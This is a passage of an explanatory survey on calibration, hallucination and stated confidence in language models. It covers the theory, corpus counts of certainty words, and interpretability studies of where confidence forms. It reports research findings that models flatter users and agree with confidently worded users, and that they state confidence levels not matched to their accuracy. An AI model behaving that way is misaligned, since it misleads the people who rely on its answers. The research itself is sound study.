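They measured confidence by agreement between samples, with 50 answers to each question, drawn with the model's own probabilities and grouped by meaning. The share of answers in the largest group is the model's semantic confidence. In the limit of many samples, the confidence in a meaning *k* is the total probability of all the strings *z* that express it:

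$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z\,:\,B_x(z)=k} p(z \mid x)$$

Here *x* is the question and *B* is the rule that assigns strings to meanings. The model is semantically calibrated if, among the questions where its confidence is 70%, the most common answer is right 70% of the time.

Their explanation starts from a model that fails this test, such as one that is right only 60% of the time when its semantic confidence is 70%. The model could reduce its log loss by about 0.023 per question if, on all such questions, it shifted probability from the strings in its largest group to the others until that group had 60%. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss.

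They then assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. This is plausible, and earlier theorems support a weaker version, but no one has proved it for real language models.

The last step concerns which adjustments are easy. A model has to start shifting probability with its first token, before it has settled on an answer. To do this, it must already be able to predict how its answers will divide among meanings, though it doesn't have to know which answer is right. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model with access to these predictions, at the start and as it writes, needs only a small addition to make the adjustment.

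By this argument, a base model that answers directly should be calibrated, and so should a model instruction-tuned on example answers, because that tuning also uses log loss. Reinforcement learning and DPO optimize something else, so the argument gives no reason to expect calibration after them, though it doesn't rule it out. Calibration should also be worse when a model reasons step by step on hard problems, because it can't predict its final answer before working it out.

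The team ran more than 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They tested the models on math problems from the school-level GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2, and on factual questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Each prompt included five worked examples.

| Model and way of answering | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
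| Base model, in a word or sentence | Calibrated | Nearly all well calibrated |
| Instruction tuning only (one Mistral model) | Calibrated | Better calibrated than the same model after DPO |
| Assistant, in a word or sentence | No guarantee | Many miscalibrated, typically overconfident |
| Base model, step by step (mathematics) | No guarantee | Underconfident |
| Assistant, step by step (mathematics) | No guarantee | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

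Among base models that answered directly, calibration did not depend on accuracy, and even models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated. This fits the theory, which requires a model to predict its own answers rather than the correct ones.

The underconfidence in step-by-step reasoning comes partly from how confidence is defined. On GSM8K, the most common final answer was almost always right, but its margin over other answers was often small. If 30 of 50 chains of reasoning agree on the right answer, the semantic confidence is only 60%. The same base models were calibrated on mathematics when they had to answer immediately.

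In a further experiment, Nakkiran and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly. They trained a small add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, how the model's answers would be distributed. They did this for all three ways of answering GSM8K questions, which gave 15 cases. Calibration was poor where the add-on predicted the answers poorly, which happened in the step-by-step cases and when the smallest model answered in full sentences. The correlation supports the theory, but it is based on only 15 cases from one family of models and one set of questions.

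These results make it unlikely that pretraining generally leaves a model's internal probabilities overconfident on ordinary factual questions. But the results depend on the training text being mostly right about those questions. Nakkiran and colleagues expect their theory not to apply to TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common human misconceptions. They also did not study the confidence that a model states in words or numbers.

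### Why a calibrated model makes false statements

A well-calibrated base model can still produce falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala proved that calibration makes falsehoods unavoidable for some kinds of fact.

Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody could work out from other facts. Suppose the training text contains many posts about lunches, and half of them report a lunch that no other post mentions. A statistical estimate by Alan Turing and I. J. Good implies that about half of new posts will report lunches that the training text didn't contain. About half of the lunches a calibrated model describes must therefore also be missing from the training text. The model has no way to distinguish which of these lunches happened, and nearly all conceivable ones did not, so about half of its statements about lunch will be false.

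In the simplest version of the theorem, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{3e^{-s}}{\delta} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{n}}$$

*MF* is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, divided by the number of documents *n*. The term *e*<sup>−*s*</sup> is an upper limit on the ratio of true to false statements among plausible statements of that kind. With δ = 0.01 and a billion documents, the last term is about 0.0002 and the one before it is 300*e*<sup>−*s*</sup>. For facts about lunches, both terms are tiny, so a well-calibrated model must hallucinate at nearly the rate *MF*. In general, the bound can't be made much stronger, because Kalai and Vempala also constructed a nearly calibrated model that hallucinates no more than this.

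Most of the theorem's assumptions make the model's task easier. Every statement in the training text is true, each document contains at most one fact, the world doesn't change and there is no prompt to mislead the model. The theorem also requires that all unseen statements look equally likely to be true, which fails if some are more predictable than others, as when a person usually eats the same lunch. "Calibrated" here has the special meaning that the statements a model generates with a given probability have that same probability, on average, in real text.

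The theorem doesn't cover arithmetic, which follows rules, and it doesn't explain invented references, since most published titles appear in many places. A low log loss alone also doesn't force a model to hallucinate. Kalai and Vempala describe a model that writes only "yay" 99% of the time and ordinary text the rest. This model is badly calibrated, but it hallucinates in less than 1% of its output, and its loss per document is at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, higher than if it always wrote ordinary text.

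The theorem adds to the second worked example by explaining why the model will always lack some answers, even if its training text is perfect. It does not cover tone, and the model's wording becomes overconfident only if the model also states its guesses as flatly as writers state facts.

Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to questions and to the answer "I don't know". In their version, each question in the training text is followed by the correct answer with some fixed probability, and otherwise by "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Allowing "I don't know" does not remove the problem, because the model learns from the text how often to say it. Suppose writers answer 98% of questions about birthdays. A model that has learned this habit, but not a particular person's birthday, will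 say "I don't know" 2% of the time and guess otherwise. If people who don't know mostly post nothing, as in the example of the bridge, the text will contain very few "I don't know" answers for the model to copy.

### What theory leaves open about stated confidence

A base model's wording matches its accuracy somewhat better if it lacks the same answers as the writers. Suppose it lacks 40 answers out of 100, as in the second example, and hedges on the same 10 questions as the writers. If those hedges have nothing to do with its own gaps, 60% of the 90 answers it states flatly are right. If all 10 fall on questions it can't answer, it gets 60 of the 90 right, or 67%. The improvement is small because well-informed writers hedge so seldom.

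According to Nakkiran and colleagues, a semantically calibrated base model can predict how its answers would be distributed before it writes one, which is the information it would need to hedge well. But log loss rewards putting that prediction into words only if doing so helps the model predict what a person would write.

As a larger model learns more of what writers know, the gap between its accuracy and theirs should shrink, and so should the overconfidence that comes from that gap. But a better predictor would also copy the writers' own overstatement more faithfully. Which source of overconfidence matters more in practice is an empirical question, because it depends on how often the claims that people call certain are true.

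This theory also doesn't settle what post-training does to stated confidence. Instruction tuning can preserve semantic calibration and still teach the model to copy the tone of example answers by people who know more than it does. *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* suggests that reinforcement learning may do better, since an agent with the wrong level of confidence will earn less reward. But this holds only if the reward penalizes the wrong level of confidence, and many tests reward guessing. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) proposes a reward that does penalize it. A reader uses the model's answer to forecast the answers to related questions, and a proper scoring rule compares those forecasts with the truth. The model then does best when its wording leads readers to the right probabilities, even if no person would have worded the answer that way.

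## Certainty words and percentages in training text and in model answers

A base model should write "certainly" about as often as people would at the same point in a text. Researchers can look for inherited habits like this by counting certainty words in human text and in model answers. Zhou and colleagues did so in 2023 to explain an odd result from a prompting experiment, and Ulmer and colleagues later compared several kinds of text with the answers of six chatbots. The counts fit poorly with the simplest explanation of inheritance, that models sound sure because their training text is full of people saying how sure they are.

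### Certainty markers in trivia prompts

Zhou and colleagues added 50 templates, such as "I think it's", to trivia prompts. The templates came from the linguistics literature, crowd workers and their own suggestions. They used 200 questions each from TriviaQA, Natural Questions (real Google searches) and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, plus 53 questions about capital cities. Every correct answer was a single word, and a response counted as right if that word appeared in the ten tokens after the prompt.

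GPT-3's accuracy depended heavily on the template. On the capitals, it was right 14% of the time after "We realize it's" and 100% of the time after many other templates. On TriviaQA, it was right 42% of the time after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". Accuracy averaged 47% after weakening phrases and 40% after strengthening ones. Factive verbs such as "know" caused much of this gap. Accuracy was 35% after templates with a factive verb and 47% after the rest.

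Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on five other models:

| Model | Accuracy after strengthening phrases | Accuracy after weakening phrases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada (smallest) | 9.1% | 7.9% |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 25.7% | 27.2% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| GPT-3 Davinci (largest) | 39.2% | 46.8% |
| text-davinci-003 (instruction-tuned) | 58.9% | 64.2% |
| GPT-4 | 79.3% | 82.2% |

The gap was widest in the largest GPT-3 model and only 3 points in GPT-4. Some confident phrases did well on the *Jeopardy!* questions, where "It must be" was the best of the 50 templates and "With 100% confidence it's" and "Undoubtedly it's" were in the top ten. A plain prompt with no template beat all 50 there, and on TriviaQA only "Online says it's" beat it. Most markers of either kind thus seem to have lowered GPT-3's accuracy.

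Unusual wording doesn't explain the pattern, since a template's perplexity had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.03). Hedges raised accuracy even though they slightly lowered GPT-3's token-probability confidence, as their meaning would suggest. When it answered correctly, the right answer had a lower probability after a hedge than after a booster on three of the four sets (53% against 55% on TriviaQA, for example).

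In all these tests the researchers chose the marker. In a smaller experiment, they gave GPT-3 about 50 examples that showed it when to add a marker itself. When the examples had hedges on low-probability answers, GPT-3 was right on 74% of the answers it hedged and 83% of the others, so its hedges were somewhat informative about accuracy. When the examples had boosters on high-probability answers, it was right on 80% of the answers it boosted and 79% of the others, so its boosters were almost uninformative.

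The position of the marker mattered more than its strength. Accuracy was 80% when the marker came after the answer and 63% when it came before. When the marker came first, accuracy was higher with boosters (67%) than with hedges (59%), the reverse of the main result. This test had only 100 questions, but it suggests that the loss of accuracy from sounding certain depends on the set-up.

### Prompt markers in newer models

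Later work has not settled whether confident prompts still make models less accurate. *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) also tested certain and uncertain wording, on about 2,000 questions, but used text-davinci-003, one of the models in the table above. Studies of newer models mostly measure whether a model agrees with the user.

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, added nudges of different strengths, from "I think maybe" to "I'm certain", to 500 prompts from each of three datasets. The prompts asked for moral verdicts, preferences between two written answers, or positions on debate questions. Their score compares how often a model picks an option when nudged towards it and away from it:

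$$S = \log_{10}\frac{P(\text{option} \mid \text{nudged towards it})}{P(\text{option} \mid \text{nudged away from it})}$$

A score of 0 means the nudge makes no difference, and a score of 1 means the model picks the option ten times as often when nudged towards it. Stronger wording mostly raised the score. When Llama 4 Scout compared written answers and the nudge was an instruction, the score rose from 0.28 for weak wording to 1.83 for strong wording, or from about 2 times as often to about 68 times. Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception on debate questions, where it tended to resist the most confident users.

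Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Don't Tell*, found a similar pattern in GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They rewrote 40 debatable questions as plain statements, beliefs ("I believe...") and convictions ("I am convinced..."), and two models graded the replies for sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement. Sycophancy was lowest for plain statements and highest for convictions. But most of the increase came between plain statements and beliefs, even though "I believe" normally weakens a claim. The models may have been responding to the user's personal stake in the claim as much as to the user's certainty.

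The user's tone may hardly matter for short factual answers. *Not One Belief* (2026) varied the user's stance ("I think you are wrong") separately from the answer the user proposed, and found that the proposed answer accounted for almost all of the effect.

Markers can also change how models judge a text. In *Style over Substance* (2026), three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviewed rewritten versions of research papers. Adding hedges to a confident version lowered its scores from all three models, but so did adding boosters to a heavily hedged version.

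Newer models clearly still react to certainty markers, and they often agree with confidently worded text or give it higher marks. None of these results shows how such wording affects accuracy on trivia questions. GPT-4's 3-point gap suggests that any remaining effect may be small.

### Who writes "I'm sure" on Stack Exchange

Zhou and colleagues searched The Pile, a large public collection of pretraining text, for an explanation of why confident prompts made GPT-3 less accurate. They counted boosters (certainty words) and hedges in its section from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. Questions contained more boosters than answers did (280 versus 104 per million words) and fewer hedges (222 versus 436). They suggested that GPT-3 might be mimicking this pattern when it answered less accurately after a confident phrase.

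They illustrated the boosters with "I'm sure" and "It must be", and the hedges with "It could be" and "Maybe it's". But the totals cover seven boosters and five hedges, and one phrase dominates each group:

| Uses per million words | In questions | In answers |
|---|---|---|
| "I know" | 245.2 | 69.0 |
| The six other boosters | 34.5 | 34.6 |
| "I think" | 162.2 | 302.7 |
| The four other hedges | 60.1 | 133.5 |

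If "I know" is excluded from the counts, boosters are equally common in questions and answers. "It must be" is nearly twice as common in answers. "I know" in a question often isn't a claim to have the answer, as in "I know how to open the file, but not how to save it". The counts therefore do little to explain why "I'm certain it's" lowered GPT-3's accuracy. The result for hedges is more robust, because they are about twice as common in answers even if "I think" is excluded.

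Context also changes what the phrases mean. In a sample of posts, the researchers found askers using "I'm sure" to admit ignorance ("I'm sure it's a simple error") or to rule out a possible cause of the problem. People who answered often used "I think" out of politeness, as in "I think this should work for you". A model that learned these uses would sometimes write "I'm sure" with little knowledge and "I think" with a lot.

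The counts also weaken the claim that models simply inherit overstated certainty from human text. Stack Exchange answers are closer to what a chatbot is asked to write than most web text is, and they contain four of the listed hedges for every listed booster. A model that copied this ratio would hedge far more often than it said "I'm sure".

However, both kinds of phrase are rare. The hedges occur about 64 times per thousand answers and the boosters about 15 times, so at least 92% of answers contain none of the twelve phrases. Many of those answers must contain hedges that were not on the list, such as "probably" or "might". Much of what a model learns from such text is probably flat statements, which readers take as fairly confident even without a booster. If models inherit a confident tone from these answers, flat statements are a more likely source than phrases such as "I'm certain". The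 researchers did not check how many of the flat answers were right.

### Percentages in text and in answers

Zhou and colleagues also put percentages into their prompts, as in "I'm 90% sure it's". They tested seven phrasings, with values from 0% to 100%, on 50 questions from each set. The percentages did not match GPT-3's accuracy well. On TriviaQA, it was right 57% of the time after "I'm 90% sure it's", and the expected calibration error across the tests ranged from 0.30 to 0.50. Accuracy usually peaked when the percentage in the prompt was between 70% and 90%, then fell at 100%. In 21 of the 28 combinations of phrasing and question set, GPT-3 gave the right answer a lower probability at 100% than at 90%.

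How people use "100%" helps make sense of this drop. After removing computer code such as "width:100%", the researchers took 50 examples from question posts and 50 from answer posts. In 44 of the 100, the writer negated the figure, as in "never be 100% accurate", and half of those expressed uncertainty, as in "I'm not 100% sure". Only 3 claimed complete certainty. If a model was trained on such posts, "100%" would have appeared in its training text more often with doubt than with a confident answer.

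Usage varies between kinds of text, though. Ulmer and colleagues counted percentages in news articles and found that 100% was unusually common, often in quotations from people who claimed to be absolutely certain.

Percentages in The Pile also cluster at round values, with small peaks at multiples of 5 and 10 and much larger ones at 50%, 95% and 100%. Many of these figures don't indicate how sure anyone is. For example, "100% organic" describes food, and the 95% in "95% confidence interval" is a statistical convention.

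Recent models' confidence ratings cluster even more heavily on a few values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to answer over 3,000 questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 in 68% of cases, and 79% of those answers were correct. GPT-5.2's most common rating was 95, and 85% of the answers it rated 95 were correct.

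Dai and Wang then gave the models unusual scales, such as 0 to 73 and 3 to 38. Only about a fifth of the whole numbers on these scales are multiples of 5, but multiples of 5 made up 71% to 83% of the models' ratings on the first scale and 58% to 68% on the second. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, with 60 meaning no confidence, the ratings stayed near the top.

Dai and Wang attribute the clustering to how often round numbers appear in pretraining data, but their evidence is indirect. Two models with public weights gave most of the probability at the confidence step to multiples of 5. This shows that the preference exists in the token probabilities, but not where it came from. Dai and Wang did not count numbers in any training text or test a base model.

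The frequency of numbers in text might explain why the models' ratings are round, but it explains poorly why they are high. The Pile has a large peak at 50%, yet 50 was not the most common rating for any of the six models. The most common rating was 90 for both Llama 4 models, 95 for the larger Qwen3 model and 100 for the smaller one. A shared habit of human writers would not obviously produce these differences between models.

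Post-training can also change how models use numbers. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) examined how models pick a number from a range. Base models did not avoid round numbers, but instruction-tuned models choosing between 1 and 100 almost never picked a multiple of 10. This avoidance, the opposite of what models do with confidence ratings, appeared only after pretraining. A model's preference for certain numbers therefore does not prove that it learned the preference from pretraining text, even if people have a similar one.

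### Certainty words in four kinds of text

Outside Stack Exchange, Ulmer and colleagues counted markers and percentages in 10,000 news articles, 1,000 arXiv papers, 50,000 Reddit comments and 500 books from Project Gutenberg. Both varied a great deal across the four sources. For example, the number 50 was much more common in books and Reddit comments than in arXiv papers. A model that imitates its training text should therefore sound more or less certain depending on the kind of text it is continuing. There may be no single human level of certainty for it to inherit.

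Ulmer and colleagues also examined 10,000 examples from each of four public datasets for instruction tuning. Strengthening words outnumbered weakening ones in Aya, OpenHermes-2.5 and UltraChat, but not in Tülu 3. They advise some caution in treating this as evidence that developers train assistants on confident answers, because ambiguous markers formed the largest group in every dataset except Aya.

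A bigger problem is their list of strengthening words, which includes "will", "should", "cannot", "fact", "likely" and "in conclusion", so "You will need two eggs" contains a strengthener. The list also treats "I believe that" as strengthening, although Zhou and colleagues classify "I believe" as a hedge. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) describes the same problem with a different list, which counted "so", "right" and "well" as boosters. Instructions and explanations naturally use "will" and "should" often, so the excess of strengtheners may reflect the subject matter more than overconfidence.

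Even a real excess would not necessarily come from human writers. Models generated the text in OpenHermes-2.5, so a model trained on it copies other models. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) gives a possible example of such copying. The phrase "testament to" occurred 222 times per million words in a collection of model-written English and 7 times per million in a comparable human collection. It was rare or absent in base models but common in instruction-tuned models from different companies, perhaps because they learned it from one another's output.

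### Do models favour the same markers as people?

Ulmer and colleagues compared their corpus counts with answers from six commercial chatbots, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each chatbot answered 100 questions per subject in several subjects from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. The researchers told the chatbots to express their confidence naturally, in words or as a percentage, or not to express it at all.

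They measured the match with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings. Take every pair of markers and check whether the one that is more common in the corpus is also more common in the model's answers. Tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Here are some invented counts for four markers:

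| Marker | Uses in corpus | Uses by model |
|---|---|---|
| may | 900 | 30 |
| could | 700 | 50 |
| likely | 200 | 10 |
| perhaps | 100 | 20 |

There are six pairs. The model reverses "may" and "could", and also "likely" and "perhaps", but keeps the other four pairs in order:

$$\tau = \frac{4 - 2}{6} \approx 0.33$$

For the real markers, tau ranged from 0.33 to 0.53, which means 67% to 77% of pairs were in the same order if there were no ties. For percentages, tau ranged from 0.06, which is close to no relation, to 0.47. Small samples probably lowered some of these figures, because 79% of whole-number percentages never occurred in the books.

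The correlations are positive, as we would expect if models imitated human text, but they could be positive for other reasons. Any two large samples of English will contain "may" more often than "incontrovertibly", even if their writers have never read each other's work. To show that models copy a particular body of text, researchers would need a baseline, such as the correlation between news articles and Reddit comments. If that is also about 0.5, then a tau of 0.5 between news articles and a chatbot's answers shows little more than that the chatbot writes ordinary English.

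The four collections are also only stand-ins for the chatbots' training data, which companies don't publish. Ulmer and colleagues note that they can't be certain the models had seen any of these texts.

All six models had also been through post-training, which can change how often a model uses markers. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) found that base models produced far fewer markers than instruction-tuned ones on the same questions, though base models may just be worse at following a request for them. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), preference training with DPO raised the number of hedges in the answers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that describes images, from 1,874 to 4,263 over three tests. The preferences came from another language model, and the paper attributes the increase to LLaVA learning that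 model's tendency to hedge. The mix of markers in a chatbot's answers therefore isn't reliable evidence of the mix in its pretraining text.

Tau compares only rankings, not the size of the differences, so a model could rank every marker as people do and still use boosters five times as often. Neither tau nor the corpus counts measure whether the marked statements were true, so they cannot show that the model has inherited people's mistakes about their own certainty.

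### The same question in different roles

In another experiment, Ulmer and colleagues had the six chatbots answer the same 250 TriviaQA questions in a neutral setting and in roles such as an employee answering a boss, a parent answering a child, a suspect under interrogation and a citizen at an audience with a monarch.

In the neutral setting, most models expressed their confidence in either words or numbers, or not at all. In front of the monarch, they almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both words and numbers. Calibration also varied across the roles and exam subjects, and the calibration error for percentages reached 44 points. In some cases boosters appeared only with right answers and hedges only with wrong ones, while in others the relationship was reversed.

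The chatbots' stated confidence changed even though the questions were identical, so it depended partly on the social situation in the prompt. A good imitator of people would do the same, since people also hedge more with their superiors.

But the chatbots may only have been following instructions. The prompts gave them goals as well as roles. The employee was to impress the boss, the scientist to appear rigorous and the suspect to avoid raising suspicion. Post-training teaches assistants to follow such instructions, and the experiment included no base models for comparison. The experiment does show that overconfidence measured in one conversation may not carry over to another, whatever its origin.

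### What open training data would allow

Some developers publish their training text, and tools exist for counting word sequences in it, so researchers could count markers of certainty in the exact text a model learned from. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compared models' predictions with counts of word sequences in their own training data, including The Pile for the Pythia models. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) found that Pythia-12B completed word sequences more easily if they were more frequent in The Pile. Both papers cover word sequences in general, so they are evidence that frequency has a broad effect, but they don't show that it governs expressions of certainty.

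Researchers could count certainty markers in the same way, comparing a base model's choices with The Pile and with a similar collection the model had never seen. A closer match with The Pile would be much better evidence of copying than a tau of 0.5 with an unrelated set of news articles.

Because the OLMo models' training data is open, researchers can also start from a single confidence rating and search for the training examples that influenced it, as *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) does.

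## Tracing stated confidence to training documents and internal signals

When a model writes "0.9" after an answer, it may be repeating a phrase it learned from text, or the number may depend on an internal signal of how likely the answer is to be right. One team looked for borrowed phrases by tracing confidence ratings back to training documents. Others looked for internal signals by altering models' internal states and measuring how the ratings changed.

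### How TracVC works

Xia, Schoenegger and Roth introduced a tracing method called TracVC in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*. They have the model answer a question, then ask it in a second prompt for the probability, between 0.0 and 1.0, that the answer is correct.

TracVC then searches the training data for ten documents that resemble the question and answer (content documents) and ten that resemble the confidence prompt and the rating (confidence documents). The search ranks documents by the words they share with the query.

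The next step estimates how much each document influenced the model. The gradient of the loss on a text shows how to change the model's parameters to make that text more or less likely. If the gradients for a document and for the exchange about confidence point the same way, training on the document should also have made the exchange more likely. TracVC measures this with the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated:

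$$\psi(d) = \frac{\nabla \ell(d)\cdot\nabla \ell(q,a,p,c)}{\|\nabla \ell(d)\|\;\|\nabla \ell(q,a,p,c)\|}$$

Here *d* is the document, *q* the question, *a* the answer, *p* the confidence prompt and *c* the rating.

Finally, TracVC compares each content document with each confidence document, which gives 100 pairs per question. The content-over-confidence ratio is the number of pairs across all questions in which the content document scores higher, divided by the number in which it scores lower.

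Suppose there are two content documents and two confidence documents. On one question, the content documents score 0.20 and 0.08 and the confidence documents score 0.15 and 0.05, so the content document scores higher in three of the four pairs. On a second question, the content documents score 0.10 and 0.02 and the confidence documents score 0.12 and 0.06, so the content document scores higher in one of the four pairs. The ratio of pairs where the content document scores higher to pairs where the confidence document does is (3 + 1) / (1 + 3) = 1, so neither kind dominates.

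Xia and colleagues applied this to three OLMo assistants on nearly 5,000 questions from five sets:

| Documents searched | OLMo2-13B | OLMo2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.75 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Post-training | 0.80 | 1.72 | 1.22 |
| Both | 0.78 | 1.42 | 1.16 |
| Both, with the rating left out of the exchange | 0.75 | 1.41 | 1.17 |

A ratio of 0.78 means content documents scored higher in 44% of pairs, compared with 59% for a ratio of 1.42 and 54% for 1.16. Xia and colleagues suggest that OLMo2-13B may imitate expressions of certainty without basing them on relevant content. They also suggest that larger models may pick up superficial patterns more easily, but they tested only one model of this size.

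Xia and colleagues repeated the analysis at several stages of post-training. Later stages raised the ratio in some models and not in others, but rarely moved it across 1. They think this may mean that pretraining determines which kind of document dominates. But the earliest versions they compared had already been through instruction tuning, and the comparison used only post-training documents, so it is weak evidence about pretraining.

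### Problems with the tracing results

Xia and colleagues used an existing index of Dolma 1.7 for pretraining documents, and they list that collection as the training data for the OLMo 2 models. But *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) names two newer collections, OLMo Mix 1124 and Dolmino Mix 1124. The web pages in OLMo Mix 1124 come from another collection, DCLM, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026). The OLMo 2 data may still overlap with Dolma 1.7, since *OLMoE* (2024) describes a mix for a related model that combines DCLM with parts of Dolma 1.7. The index suits OLMo-7B better, because the first OLMo models were trained on Dolma (*OLMo*, 2024).

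The pretraining ratios for the two OLMo 2 models may therefore reflect documents that the models were not trained on. The post-training ratios don't have this problem, and each falls on the same side of 1 as the corresponding pretraining ratio.

Keyword search also misses relevant documents that use different words and can retrieve irrelevant ones that contain "confidence". Xia and colleagues acknowledge this, and they note that influence estimates for single documents are noisy and sometimes predict the effects of retraining poorly.

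The conclusion can also depend on how the scores are summarized. For OLMo2-13B, the ratio was below 1 even though content documents had the higher average influence. OLMo-7B had a ratio above 1, but more than half the time its most influential document was a confidence document from pretraining.

Leaving the rating out of the exchange hardly changed the ratios, as the last row of the table shows. Xia and colleagues take this as a sign that the method is robust, but a measure that is almost the same without the rating can't explain why the model wrote 0.9 and not 0.5. They also did not test whether models with lower ratios are more overconfident.

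### Where stated confidence forms

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Later layers can use a token's activations to process that token and the ones after it, but not the ones before it. Researchers can therefore tell whether a confidence signal forms before the model receives a request for one.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced stated confidence to internal signals, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Their prompt contained a trivia question, the model's own answer, a line break and then a request to choose a confidence category. They found the confidence signal at the line break straight after the answer. If the model assessed its answer only on request, the signal should first appear later, near the end of the prompt.

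One of several techniques they used to show this was activation steering. Researchers take the difference between a model's average activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then add or subtract it while the model runs. Adding the difference at the line break raised the model's stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered that confidence, with the largest effects in layers 21 to 25. At the colon just before the rating, the largest effects were in layers 30 to 35. Steering the token after the line break had no effect.

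In activation patching, researchers disrupt part of a computation and then restore one piece to see whether the original behaviour returns. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues replaced the answer's activations with averages on questions where the model was confident, which reduced its stated confidence to the lowest category. Restoring the original activations only at the line break brought back part of that confidence.

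They then copied the line-break activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. The question and answer in the text stayed the same, but stated confidence fell more than it did after a swap between two high-confidence questions. This suggests the activations carry information about confidence, not just the answer's content.

The researchers traced the path of this information by stopping some tokens from drawing on others. With a short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, cutting the link from the line break to the final colon changed the rating in up to about 21% of cases. Cutting the colon's links to the question and answer changed it in only about 10%, no more than a control did. The model therefore seems to assess the answer as soon as it is complete and retrieve the result when giving a rating.

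The signal contains information beyond the token probabilities. Activations at the line break explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while six measures based on token probability explained 10%. Even with this extra information, the confidence ratings were no more useful than the average token probability of the answer, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.75.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that the rating is a stock phrase, but they do not rule out imitation. A model also needs some internal estimate of how sure a human writer would be to predict whether that writer would sound sure at a given point. The signal that Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues found could be such an estimate, learned because it helps predict text.

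### How much the rating depends on the answer

Smaller models' confidence ratings may have little to do with the answers being rated. In *ADVICE*, Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) sampled up to 30 answers to each question from Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, then compared the probabilities that the model gave to each possible rating after different answers. For many pairs of answers, these probabilities were nearly the same.

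Some of this is reasonable, because two equally doubtful answers deserve the same rating. But the ratings also barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs on TriviaQA of 0.56 for Llama and 0.53 for Gemma. Seo and colleagues then trained the models to give different ratings to right and wrong answers to the same question. Both AUROCs rose to 0.77, and they also rose on an exam not used in training. The models could evidently learn to better use information about their answers.

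This is compatible with the results for Gemma 3 27B, a larger model whose ratings were more informative to begin with. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues also erased the answer completely in the patching experiment, while Seo and colleagues replaced one plausible answer with another. A rating could depend on whether there is an answer to assess, but not much on which answer it is.

A default towards high numbers could produce that pattern. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for such a default in two 3-billion-parameter assistants in *Wired for Overconfidence*. They measured how strongly each model favored numbers from 70 to 99 over numbers from 0 to 30 when it rated an answer. About 3,000 internal connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, accounted for 74% to 79% of this preference. Mostly the same components were involved across three sets of questions, and they responded to the answer largely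 regardless of whether it was right.

Steering these components reduced the Llama model's ECE on PopQA, a set of factual questions, from 0.57 to 0.02. But an ECE of 0.57 means the model got most of the questions wrong, so lowering every rating would also have produced much of this reduction. The improvement was smaller on MMLU. Zhao and colleagues also identified the components using only wrong answers where inserting the right answer made the model *less* confident, so the components may not explain overconfidence in general.

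### A separate signal for accuracy

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for information about accuracy that is missing from models' confidence ratings. They asked base models to answer each question 50 times and calculated the share of right answers. They then fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts this share from the model's activations before it starts to answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy.

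A second probe predicted the rating the model gave when asked only how confident it was. The two probes used almost unrelated patterns of activation (cosine similarity below 0.04). When the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, the patterns for high confidence and high accuracy became opposed, with a cosine similarity as low as −0.63.

Miao and Ungar call this a "readout failure", meaning that the models contain the information but don't use it in their ratings. They used the accuracy probe to decide how far to steer each rating. On a set of mathematics problems, this reduced the ECE of three models from 0.15–0.36 to 0.03–0.11.

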